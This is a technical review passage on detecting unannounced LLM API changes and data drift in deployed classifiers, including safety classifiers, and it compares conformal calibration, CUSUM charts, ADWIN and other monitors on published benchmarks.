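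### Detecting an unannounced model change

Providers of language models often offer fixed versions, which users expect to stay the same, but changes still happen. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of serving faults that degraded Claude's responses in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The paper also cites a public changelog showing that the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

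Users can test for such changes without knowing any true answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token of output together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because the provider processes each request alongside others and on different hardware. The test therefore compares averages:

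1. Collect ten responses from the reference period and ten new ones.
2. For each token, take the difference between its average log probability in the two groups.
3. Average the absolute differences over all the tokens.
4. Shuffle the 20 responses between the groups many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one.

If that happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, for example, the test signals a change.

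The researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. An altered model got a higher test result than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing answers to 100 algebra questions gave 87.8%, and comparing the text of longer responses gave 67.0%. The test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect because it changes the weights much less. In one model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one ordinary step.

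One request an hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (models as served by particular providers) every hour and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models. No provider confirmed the details, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The method's main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints tested on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the log probabilities it needs.

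The 2026 method, B3IT, needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. If the raw score for one token rises by 0.05 relative to the other, its probability goes from 50% to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at 0.01.

The software sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce different answers. It records 50 responses to each of five prompts, then compares three new responses per prompt with that record. The method averages over the prompts because a single one would be unreliable. If a prompt has two equally likely tokens, all three new responses will be the same a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed.

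B3IT distinguished altered models from unaltered ones about 90% of the time, and hourly tests cost $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method achieved 88% and cost $67. Log-probability tracking is cheaper than both where it is available. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight, one of which matched the replacement listed in Together AI's changelog.

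Both tests show that a model has changed, but not whether its coverage has worsened. The developer can find out by running the stored buffer through the changed model and refitting the threshold. This requires no new outcomes, so responding to an alarm about a harmless change takes little effort.

### What score monitors detect

A drift monitor can also track the model's own outputs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four classifiers that estimate the probability that a prompt is harmful. Two had 86 million parameters each, Llama Guard 3 had 8 billion, and ShieldGemma had 9 billion.

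Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or prompts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 probabilities with the first 100 or 200. It measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. Leong set the alarm level using 50 streams without a shift.

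The monitor detected the shift in 86.8% of 800 runs. A run counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and a paired stream without a shift produced no alarm. Every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm, so the other 13.2% of runs failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. False-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9.5% depending on the classifier. The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. For Llama Guard, the average ranged from 28 to 94 prompts across shifts, so the delay on one kind of shift is a poor guide to the delay on others.

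These figures measure detection of changed inputs, not of lost accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful and all the earlier ones were harmless, so a perfectly accurate classifier would have given the two groups very different probabilities and triggered the alarm. A classifier that wrongly gave the harmful prompts low probabilities might not have triggered it.

Harmless variety in prompts can also cause alarms. When Leong tested one classifier on ordinary prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on a representative sample of this traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. A developer therefore has to calibrate the monitor on real traffic rather than on the classifier's training data.

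A window test is also slow to detect a small but persistent change, because it forgets old evidence. In a simulation where a fixed share of the prompts came from a new source, Leong compared it with a CUSUM chart:

| Share of new prompts | CUSUM chart | KS window test |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Detected after about 930 prompts | Not reliably detected |
| 12% | Always detected, after 88 prompts on average | Detected 55% of the time, after 1,421 |
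| 20% | Reliably detected | Detected at least 80% of the time, after about 365 |

The advantage may not carry over to real traffic. The simulation drew its probabilities from a simple bell-shaped distribution, and CUSUM's false-alarm rate on the mixed prompts stayed between 6% and 7% in one of two runs but rose to nearly 100% in the other.

### Reweighting old outcomes for new inputs

If the distribution of inputs has changed but the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't, old outcomes can still give the right threshold. Weighted conformal prediction, the method behind the weights in WATCH, weights each old score by the ratio of its input's new frequency to its old frequency. It sets the threshold as with decaying weights, except that the new case is weighted by its own ratio instead of 1. The coverage guarantee then holds if the weights are exact.

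The developer has to estimate the weights, usually with a second classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones, as in WATCH. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier gives an input a 75% probability of being new, that input's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

Leong found that this step failed for three of the four safety classifiers. The second classifier received each prompt as a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers taken from inside the safety classifier. With so many numbers and only 300 calibration prompts, it could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of being new, and all the weights fell to the software's minimum of 0.1. Equal weights can't adapt the threshold to the new prompts. They only moved it from about the 271st to the 279th of the 300 scores, because the new case kept a weight of 1.

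Coverage on paraphrased harmful prompts, with a 90% target, shows the result:

| Classifier | Before the shift | After, unweighted | After, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

The weights have stopped working, so the effective sample size stays at its maximum of 300. The failure is easy to overlook because that value normally means that the weights have not reduced precision.

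Compressing the lists to 32 numbers raised coverage on a collection of real attempts to bypass safety rules, from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But Llama Guard's effective sample size was only about 20, which implies noise of nearly seven percentage points in its coverage. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both models.

Even the successful results don't show that the method corrects for a change in inputs alone. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones harmful, so the mix of true answers changed as well. The study also didn't measure the size of the prediction sets, so some of the added coverage may have come from larger sets.

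Before relying on the weights, a developer should test the second classifier on inputs it hasn't seen. When Leong split prompts from a single source into two random groups, a classifier identified the group correctly for 94% of the prompts it had trained on but did little better than guessing on others, because it had memorized the training prompts. Compressing the inputs reduces that problem. If the classifier still separates old cases from new ones almost perfectly on unseen inputs, weighting can't help, because few of the old cases resemble the new ones.

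### Why coverage can't be certified without outcomes

Weighting and score monitors can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs stay the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of new clinical guidelines that assign a different diagnosis to patients with the same features. The model's probabilities and prediction sets don't change, because the patients and the model are the same as before.

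Suppose a monitor uses only inputs and model outputs and has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If only the outcomes change, so that the true answer is always one that the prediction set leaves out, coverage falls to zero. But the monitor's data have exactly the same distribution as before, so its chance of raising an alarm is still at most 5%, even with a longer stream or a more sensitive test.

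The same argument applies to any attempt to certify coverage. Without outcomes or an assumption about them, the only prediction sets with guaranteed coverage are those that contain every candidate. Suppose we assume that the probabilities of the outcomes for a given input have changed by at most five percentage points in total variation. Then that change can lower coverage at a fixed threshold by at most five points. But we can't check the assumption using only inputs and model outputs. Dolin and colleagues likewise note that a test for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes has to examine them together, so it needs outcomes from after deployment.

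Checking the miss rate doesn't take many outcomes. If the prediction sets miss 10 of 100 randomly sampled recent cases, the developer can be 95% confident that the current miss rate is below about 17%, however the inputs or their relation to the outcomes have changed. This bound is much tighter than the 35% that the Drift2Act formula gives for the same sample, because it applies to a single check planned in advance. A developer who repeats the check every week needs one of the sequential monitors to limit false alarms.

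## Speed and false alarms compared, and how to choose

Published tests of monitors report false alarms in different units, and most run each monitor at its library's default settings. On a common scale, several of the fastest monitors raise the most false alarms.

### Converting between false-alarm measures

Because a CUSUM chart's false alarms come at a nearly constant rate, its chance of raising one within m outcomes is about

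1 − e^(−m/A),

where A is the average run length. The simulations by Franck and colleagues support this formula. It implies a standard deviation of the run length about equal to the mean, and across their eight settings without drift the standard deviations were 195 to 212, a little below the means. Early false alarms were slightly rarer than the formula predicts, because the chart starts at zero and needs time to climb.

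The table applies the formula to 2,500 outcomes, the length of the drift-free period in the benchmark below, and to 18,250 outcomes, a year's worth at 50 a day. The delays are for the chart of misses in the running example, with the alarm level set to guarantee each average run length.

| Average run length | False alarm within 2,500 outcomes | Within 18,250 | Alarm level | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
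| 200 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 5.3 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 22% | 84% | 9.2 | 52 |
| 64,500 | 3.8% | 25% | 11.1 | 63 |

Reducing the chance of a false alarm from near certainty to 3.8% adds only 33 outcomes of delay. By the closer estimate used earlier for CUSUM charts, a level of 8.4 is enough for an average run length of 64,500, with a delay of about 48 outcomes.

The formula doesn't fit monitors with a lifetime limit, because their false alarms become rarer the longer they run. A chart and a lifetime-limited monitor can both raise false alarms on 3.8% of streams of 2,500 outcomes, so a test that short can't distinguish them. After a year of 50 outcomes a day, the chart has raised false alarms on 25% of streams, while the other monitor is still below its limit of 5%.

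### The FriedmanDrift benchmark

Farran compared PITMonitor with the seven drift detectors in river, a Python library for streaming data. The test used FriedmanDrift, an artificial stream of numerical forecasting problems. A neural network trained on 10,000 cases made the forecasts and wasn't updated afterward. Each of the 10,000 test streams had 2,500 outcomes before the drift and 2,500 after it.

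The drift was abrupt, gradual or local. Abrupt drift changed the whole relation between inputs and outcomes at once. Gradual drift mixed old and new cases equally for 500 outcomes before switching fully to the new ones. Local drift affected only part of the input space at first, then expanded twice. Each run ended at its first alarm, so a stream with a false alarm could not count as a detection.

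| Monitor | Streams with a false alarm | Delay, abrupt | Delay, gradual | Delay, local | Local drift detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 | 99.1% |
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 | 96.2% |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 | 52.5% |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 | 22.0% |
| HDDM_W | 90.5% | 15 | 46 | 586 | 9.4% |
| EDDM | 91.3% | 344 | 562 | 1,759 | 1.6% |
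| KSWIN | 97% | 16 | 172 | 656 | 2.8% |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 | 0.4% |

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) had both the fewest false alarms and the shortest delays of any usable monitor. It keeps a window of recent values and repeatedly splits it into an older part of n₀ values and a newer part of n₁. In the usual implementation, it signals drift when the two averages differ by more than

√(2vLr) + (2/3)Lr, where r = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and L = ln(2 ln n / δ).

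Here v is the variance of the n values in the window, and δ sets the sensitivity. The window grows until ADWIN signals a change, then shrinks because ADWIN drops the older values.

The delay of 27 reflects ADWIN's checking schedule more than its speed. By default, ADWIN looks for a change only at every 32nd outcome. The first check after outcome 2,500 is at 2,528, which gives a delay of exactly 27 if the first drifted outcome counts as zero. Both changes were so large that ADWIN almost certainly signaled at its first check on nearly every stream, which would also explain why the delay was the same for abrupt and gradual drift. In the running example, where the miss rate jumps from 10% to 31.6%, the formula gives a delay of about 90 outcomes with the default δ of 0.002 and 2,500 quiet outcomes, plus up to 31 more until the next check. That is slower than any of the CUSUM settings above.

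ADWIN's guarantee on false alarms is also weaker than PITMonitor's. The documentation for Menelaus, another drift-detection library, describes δ as the maximum probability of an incorrect detection. Farran points out that this limit applies to a single window, and the number of tests grows with the stream. The quiet half of each test stream contained 78 checks. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of a false alarm, about 14% of streams would have had at least one. The measured rate of 0.9% is much lower because the formula is cautious and neighboring checks share most of their data, but nothing guarantees a similar rate on a longer stream.

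PITMonitor was weakest on local drift, where its alarm came an average of 1,919 outcomes after the drift began. If the three stages came at equal intervals, the last began about 1,667 outcomes after the first, so the alarm usually came only once the drift had reached its full extent.

### Delays that leave out failures

Page-Hinkley's delay of one outcome was measured only on the 0.4% of streams, about 40 in 10,000, that had no false alarm in the first half. A monitor that raises alarms at random every few hundred outcomes would also appear fast on the few streams where it raised no alarm before the drift.

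Missed drifts also make the average delay too low. DDM's average of 2,050 on local drift covers only the 22% of streams where it signaled in time. It never signaled on another 69%. Counting each of those as 2,500, the shortest delay they could have had, raises the average to about 2,390. The same correction raises HDDM_A's average from 2,032 to about 2,240.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, likewise warn that delay needs to be read together with the share of drifts detected. They tested 14 detectors on seven real data sets to which they had added artificial changes. One detector, based on a geometric moving average, caught at least 97% of the drifts, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct.

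### What default settings do to the ranking

Page-Hinkley's threshold is the likely cause of its 99.6% false-alarm rate. The method itself can't be the cause, because it is a CUSUM chart in another notation. In CapyMOA, a library similar to river, the default threshold is 50 and the default tolerance is 0.005, whatever the scale of the numbers being monitored.

In a rough calculation, the performance of the default settings depends heavily on the signal's scale. Hits and misses at a 10% miss rate have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the expected mean is known, the defaults then give a false alarm about every 460,000 outcomes on average and take about 240 outcomes to detect the jump to 31.6%. For forecast errors with a standard deviation of 3, the sum exceeds 50 by chance about every 300 outcomes. The defaults are therefore too slow for the hits and misses and useless for the forecast errors.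 Farran gave hits and misses only to the four detectors that require them, so Page-Hinkley received numerical errors.

Cerqueira and colleagues observed the opposite failure, with Page-Hinkley catching at most 7% of abrupt drifts even after tuning. Their detectors mostly monitored whether each classification was right or wrong. Their search range was partly responsible for the result, although they suggest that the method has fundamental limitations. Four of the six forgetting factors they tried were 0.99 or lower. With a factor of 0.99, a rise of 20 percentage points in the error rate can lift the sum to only 20 on average, which is below the lowest threshold they tried, 30.

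Their classifiers also kept learning from every outcome, so the errors a drift caused soon faded. That makes drift harder to detect than in FriedmanDrift, where the network was frozen. A team monitoring a fixed version of a language model is closer to Farran's setting.

The model being monitored can matter more than the choice of detector. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, ran the same detectors at default settings on the same artificial stream, changing only the classifier whose errors they monitored:

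| Detector | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Adaptive decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 9,728 | 6,846 | 4,365 |
| CUSUM | 91,195 | 70,801 | 28,891 |
| DDM | 238,456 | 1,408 | 23,130 |

The figures are the average number of outcomes between false alarms. The conversion formula puts DDM's chance of a false alarm in 2,500 outcomes at about 1% with naive Bayes and 83% with the decision tree. ADWIN's chance was between 23% and 44%, compared with 0.9% on FriedmanDrift. In a larger comparison on 16 data sets, Iovine and colleagues found that ADWIN was among the fastest detectors but prone to false alarms, while Page-Hinkley was conservative and slow. Either detector may behave differently on a new stream.

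A fairer comparison first sets every monitor to the same false-alarm rate. Oda (2026) attempted this in *What Changed*, testing seven monitors on four kinds of stream, with ten runs of 20,000 outcomes for each kind. Page-Hinkley looked good at its default settings, raising false alarms in 13% of runs and missing 5% of changes. When Oda raised its threshold until it gave no false alarms on separate streams without drift, it missed every shift in a numerical cutoff, one of the kinds of change tested. DDM and a variant of it raised false alarms at every setting tried. Oda's own monitor raised no false alarms and missed no changes, but it took between 500 and 1,650 outcomes to detect them. Moreover, finding no errors in 40 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to 9%.

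The same paper gives two figures for how much slower a valid betting monitor is than repeating an ordinary test. The abstract reports 20% extra delay, while a figure caption reports delays 1.8 to 2.6 times as long on clear changes. The monitor's benefit was largest in borderline cases, where the repeated test gave an answer in 63% of runs and those answers split almost evenly between the two possibilities, as random guesses would.

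*When to Retrain* (2026) describes a practical way to tune on past data, which is to allow at most one false alarm before the drift, then choose the setting with the shortest delay, using accuracy to break ties. The safe range can be narrow. For ADWIN, a δ of 0.002 gave no false alarms, while 0.001 sometimes missed an abrupt drift entirely.

### Four set-ups on the running example

These benchmarks leave out rolling refits and adaptive thresholds because neither raises an alarm. But every method has a recovery time, which *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* defines as the number of steps until coverage returns to its target. The table uses a looser standard and counts a method as recovered when its miss rate falls to 15%, because an adaptive threshold approaches 10% without reaching it. As before, the mean score doubles. After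 an alarm, the developer discards the scores from before the change and refits on the rest after every new outcome.

| Set-up | What it guarantees | Outcomes to alarm | Outcomes to repair | Steady noise (points) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling refit, window of 500 | 90% average coverage if the window resembles the next case | No alarm | 304 | 1.3 | None, but the threshold keeps moving |
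| Adaptive threshold, step of 0.05 | A long-run miss rate of 10% on any sequence of bounded scores | No alarm | 287 | 1.5 | None, but the threshold keeps moving |
| CUSUM chart at level 7, then refill | An average run length of at least 1,100 (about 15,600 in practice) | 40 | About 40 | 2.1 with 200 scores, 0.9 with 1,000 | Certain eventually |
| Monitor with a 5% lifetime limit, then refill | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 81 after 1,000 quiet outcomes, 97 after 10,000 | About the same | As for the CUSUM chart | At most 5% of unchanged streams |

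The repair after an alarm is rough at first. With 40 scores, the new threshold's miss rate has a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

For small changes the ranking reverses, and a rolling refit allows fewer extra misses than a chart. If the mean score rises only to 1.2, a chart testing 10% against 30% takes about 660 outcomes to raise an alarm and allows about 31 extra misses in that time. A rolling refit with a window of 500 adapts fully after 500 outcomes and allows about 12. A chart is therefore better for sudden faults, and a rolling refit is better for drift too slow or too small to trigger an alarm.

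For a rolling refit or adaptive threshold, the equivalent of a false alarm is a threshold that moves when nothing has changed. With a window of 500, the threshold still moves up and down by about 0.13 around 2.303. For a classifier, the minimum probability for including an answer then varies between roughly 8.8% and 11.4%. Borderline answers enter and leave the sets, and any rule that sends large sets to a person sends different cases from week to week. These changes are easy to overlook because nobody has to investigate them, but they never stop. With a chart whose average run length is 10,000, the threshold stays fixed most of the time.

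The choice of adaptive rule matters less than the error scores it uses. The study of retrospective adjustment tested five rules on a simulated stream with one abrupt change. When the forecaster's old errors were left as first recorded, the average interval width was between 3.76 and 4.16, and coverage was about 95%, above the 90% target. When the old errors were recomputed with the current model, the width fell to between 2.72 and 3.04, and coverage was 90% to 91%. *OmniST* (2026), a study of forecasts for sensor networks, combined a rolling window with an adaptive correction. The combination met its coverage target over time more reliably than either part alone, but its intervals were wider.

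### A worked deployment

Suppose a language-model classifier sorts 2,000 customer messages a day and outputs prediction sets with a 90% coverage target. Staff check a random 50 of the messages on the same day. The vendor has announced an update for next month. The users are also changing, which raises the mean score by 10% every 100 days.

Each checked message stands for 40, so every extra miss among the checked ones means about 40 in the full traffic. If the mean score doubled without warning, the set-ups would compare as follows:

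| Set-up | Outcomes | Days | Extra misses in all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM chart, 10% against 30%, level 9.2 | 52 | 1.0 | 450 |
| CUSUM chart, 12% against 30%, level 9.2 | 69 | 1.4 | 600 |
| 5% lifetime limit, after 10,000 quiet outcomes | 97 | 1.9 | 840 |
| Adaptive threshold, step of 0.05 | 287 | 5.7 | 1,840 |
| Moving window of 500 | 304 | 6.1 | 1,680 |
| Moving window of 2,000 | 1,216 | 24 | 6,720 |

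The rows for monitors give the number of misses up to the alarm. The other rows give the time until the miss rate falls to 15% and the total number of extra misses.

**A rolling refit with a long window suits the slow change.** Without a refit, the miss rate would reach 18.5% after a year. The rule for gradual drift puts the best window at about 2,000 outcomes, or 40 days of checks. With that window, the threshold lags by about 20 days, which adds 0.5 points to the miss rate, and the noise is 0.7 points. A window of 500 outcomes would nearly remove the lag but double the noise.

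**For the announced update, the developer refits the threshold before release.** The 2,000 stored messages also serve as the buffer. The developer runs them through the new version, fits the threshold on 1,500 and tests it on the other 500. Measured coverage should then be within about three percentage points of 90% in 19 releases out of 20. After the test, all 2,000 rescored messages go into the rolling window. Skipping this step would be the most damaging mistake, because if the update doubled the scores, a window full of old scores would take 24 days to bring the miss rate down to 15%.

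**To detect sudden faults, the developer uses a CUSUM chart of misses at a frozen threshold.** The chart tests a miss rate of 12% against 30%. The baseline is 12% rather than 10% because slow drift gradually raises the miss rate at any frozen threshold. At the current rate of drift, the miss rate takes 86 days to rise from 10% to 12%, so the developer replaces the frozen threshold every 12 weeks and after every update. With an alarm level of 9.2, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 10,000 outcomes, and probably about 160,000, for miss rates up to 12%. That is roughly a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year.

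When the chart signals, the developer first uses the stored messages to check whether the model has changed. Franck and colleagues advise against simply recalibrating, because the cause may be an unannounced model version or a new kind of case that calls for a different response.

The alarm level depends on what a false alarm costs. Let F be that cost, measured in missed messages, D the extra misses per outcome of delay, μ the average evidence per outcome after a change, and T the number of outcomes between real faults. The total cost per outcome is D × level/(μT) from delay plus F/A from false alarms, where A grows in proportion to e^level. It is lowest at

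A = FμT/D.

Here D is 0.216 × 40 = 8.6 and μ is 0.133. With one real fault a year, the best average run length is about 280 × F. An average run length of 160,000 therefore suits a team that would accept about 570 extra missed messages to avoid one false alarm. Few teams know F precisely, but a rough estimate is enough because a tenfold error changes the delay by only 17 outcomes, or a third of a day.

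### Facts that would change the choice

**Number of outcomes checked per day**

With five checks a day instead of 50, the chart's delay grows from 1.4 days to two weeks. The users' drift is also ten times faster per outcome, so the best window shrinks to about 440 outcomes, which take 88 days to collect. Checking more outcomes would help more than any change of method. With 5,000 checks a day, an average run length of 160,000 outcomes means a false alarm about once a month. Increasing the average time between false alarms to ten years adds about 36 outcomes, or ten minutes, to the delay.

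When outcomes arrive 30 days late, every delay in the table grows by 1,500 outcomes, so the differences between the methods hardly matter. When Oda delayed outcomes by 1,000 and then 2,000 cases, detecting a changed relation between inputs and outcomes took 2,300 and then 3,300 cases, up from 1,300. Changes in the inputs alone were as easy to detect as before. A service with such late outcomes should focus on buffers and on tests of the model and its inputs.

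The choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm takes the classifier offline or triggers a report to a regulator, the monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms is worth using, even though it adds about half a day of delay. If nobody is available to investigate, a chart is pointless. A window of 500 or an adaptive threshold would then repair a sudden fault in about six days, with more noise the rest of the time. The adaptive threshold is better if the errors keep swinging back and forth.

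*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) criticizes research on drift detectors for judging them by delay and false alarms instead of by how useful the resulting action is. Some comparisons support this criticism. In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), six detectors paired with a naive Bayes classifier on abrupt drift led to exactly the same average accuracy in ranking cases. In Oda's tests, retraining after an alarm raised accuracy from 60% to 86% when the rule behind the outcomes had changed. When only the inputs had changed, retraining raised accuracy by 0.2 points and used 2,000 labels, which is 40 days of checking for the classifier above. For a team that would retrain after every alarm, finding the cause of the drift therefore matters more than detecting it a day sooner.
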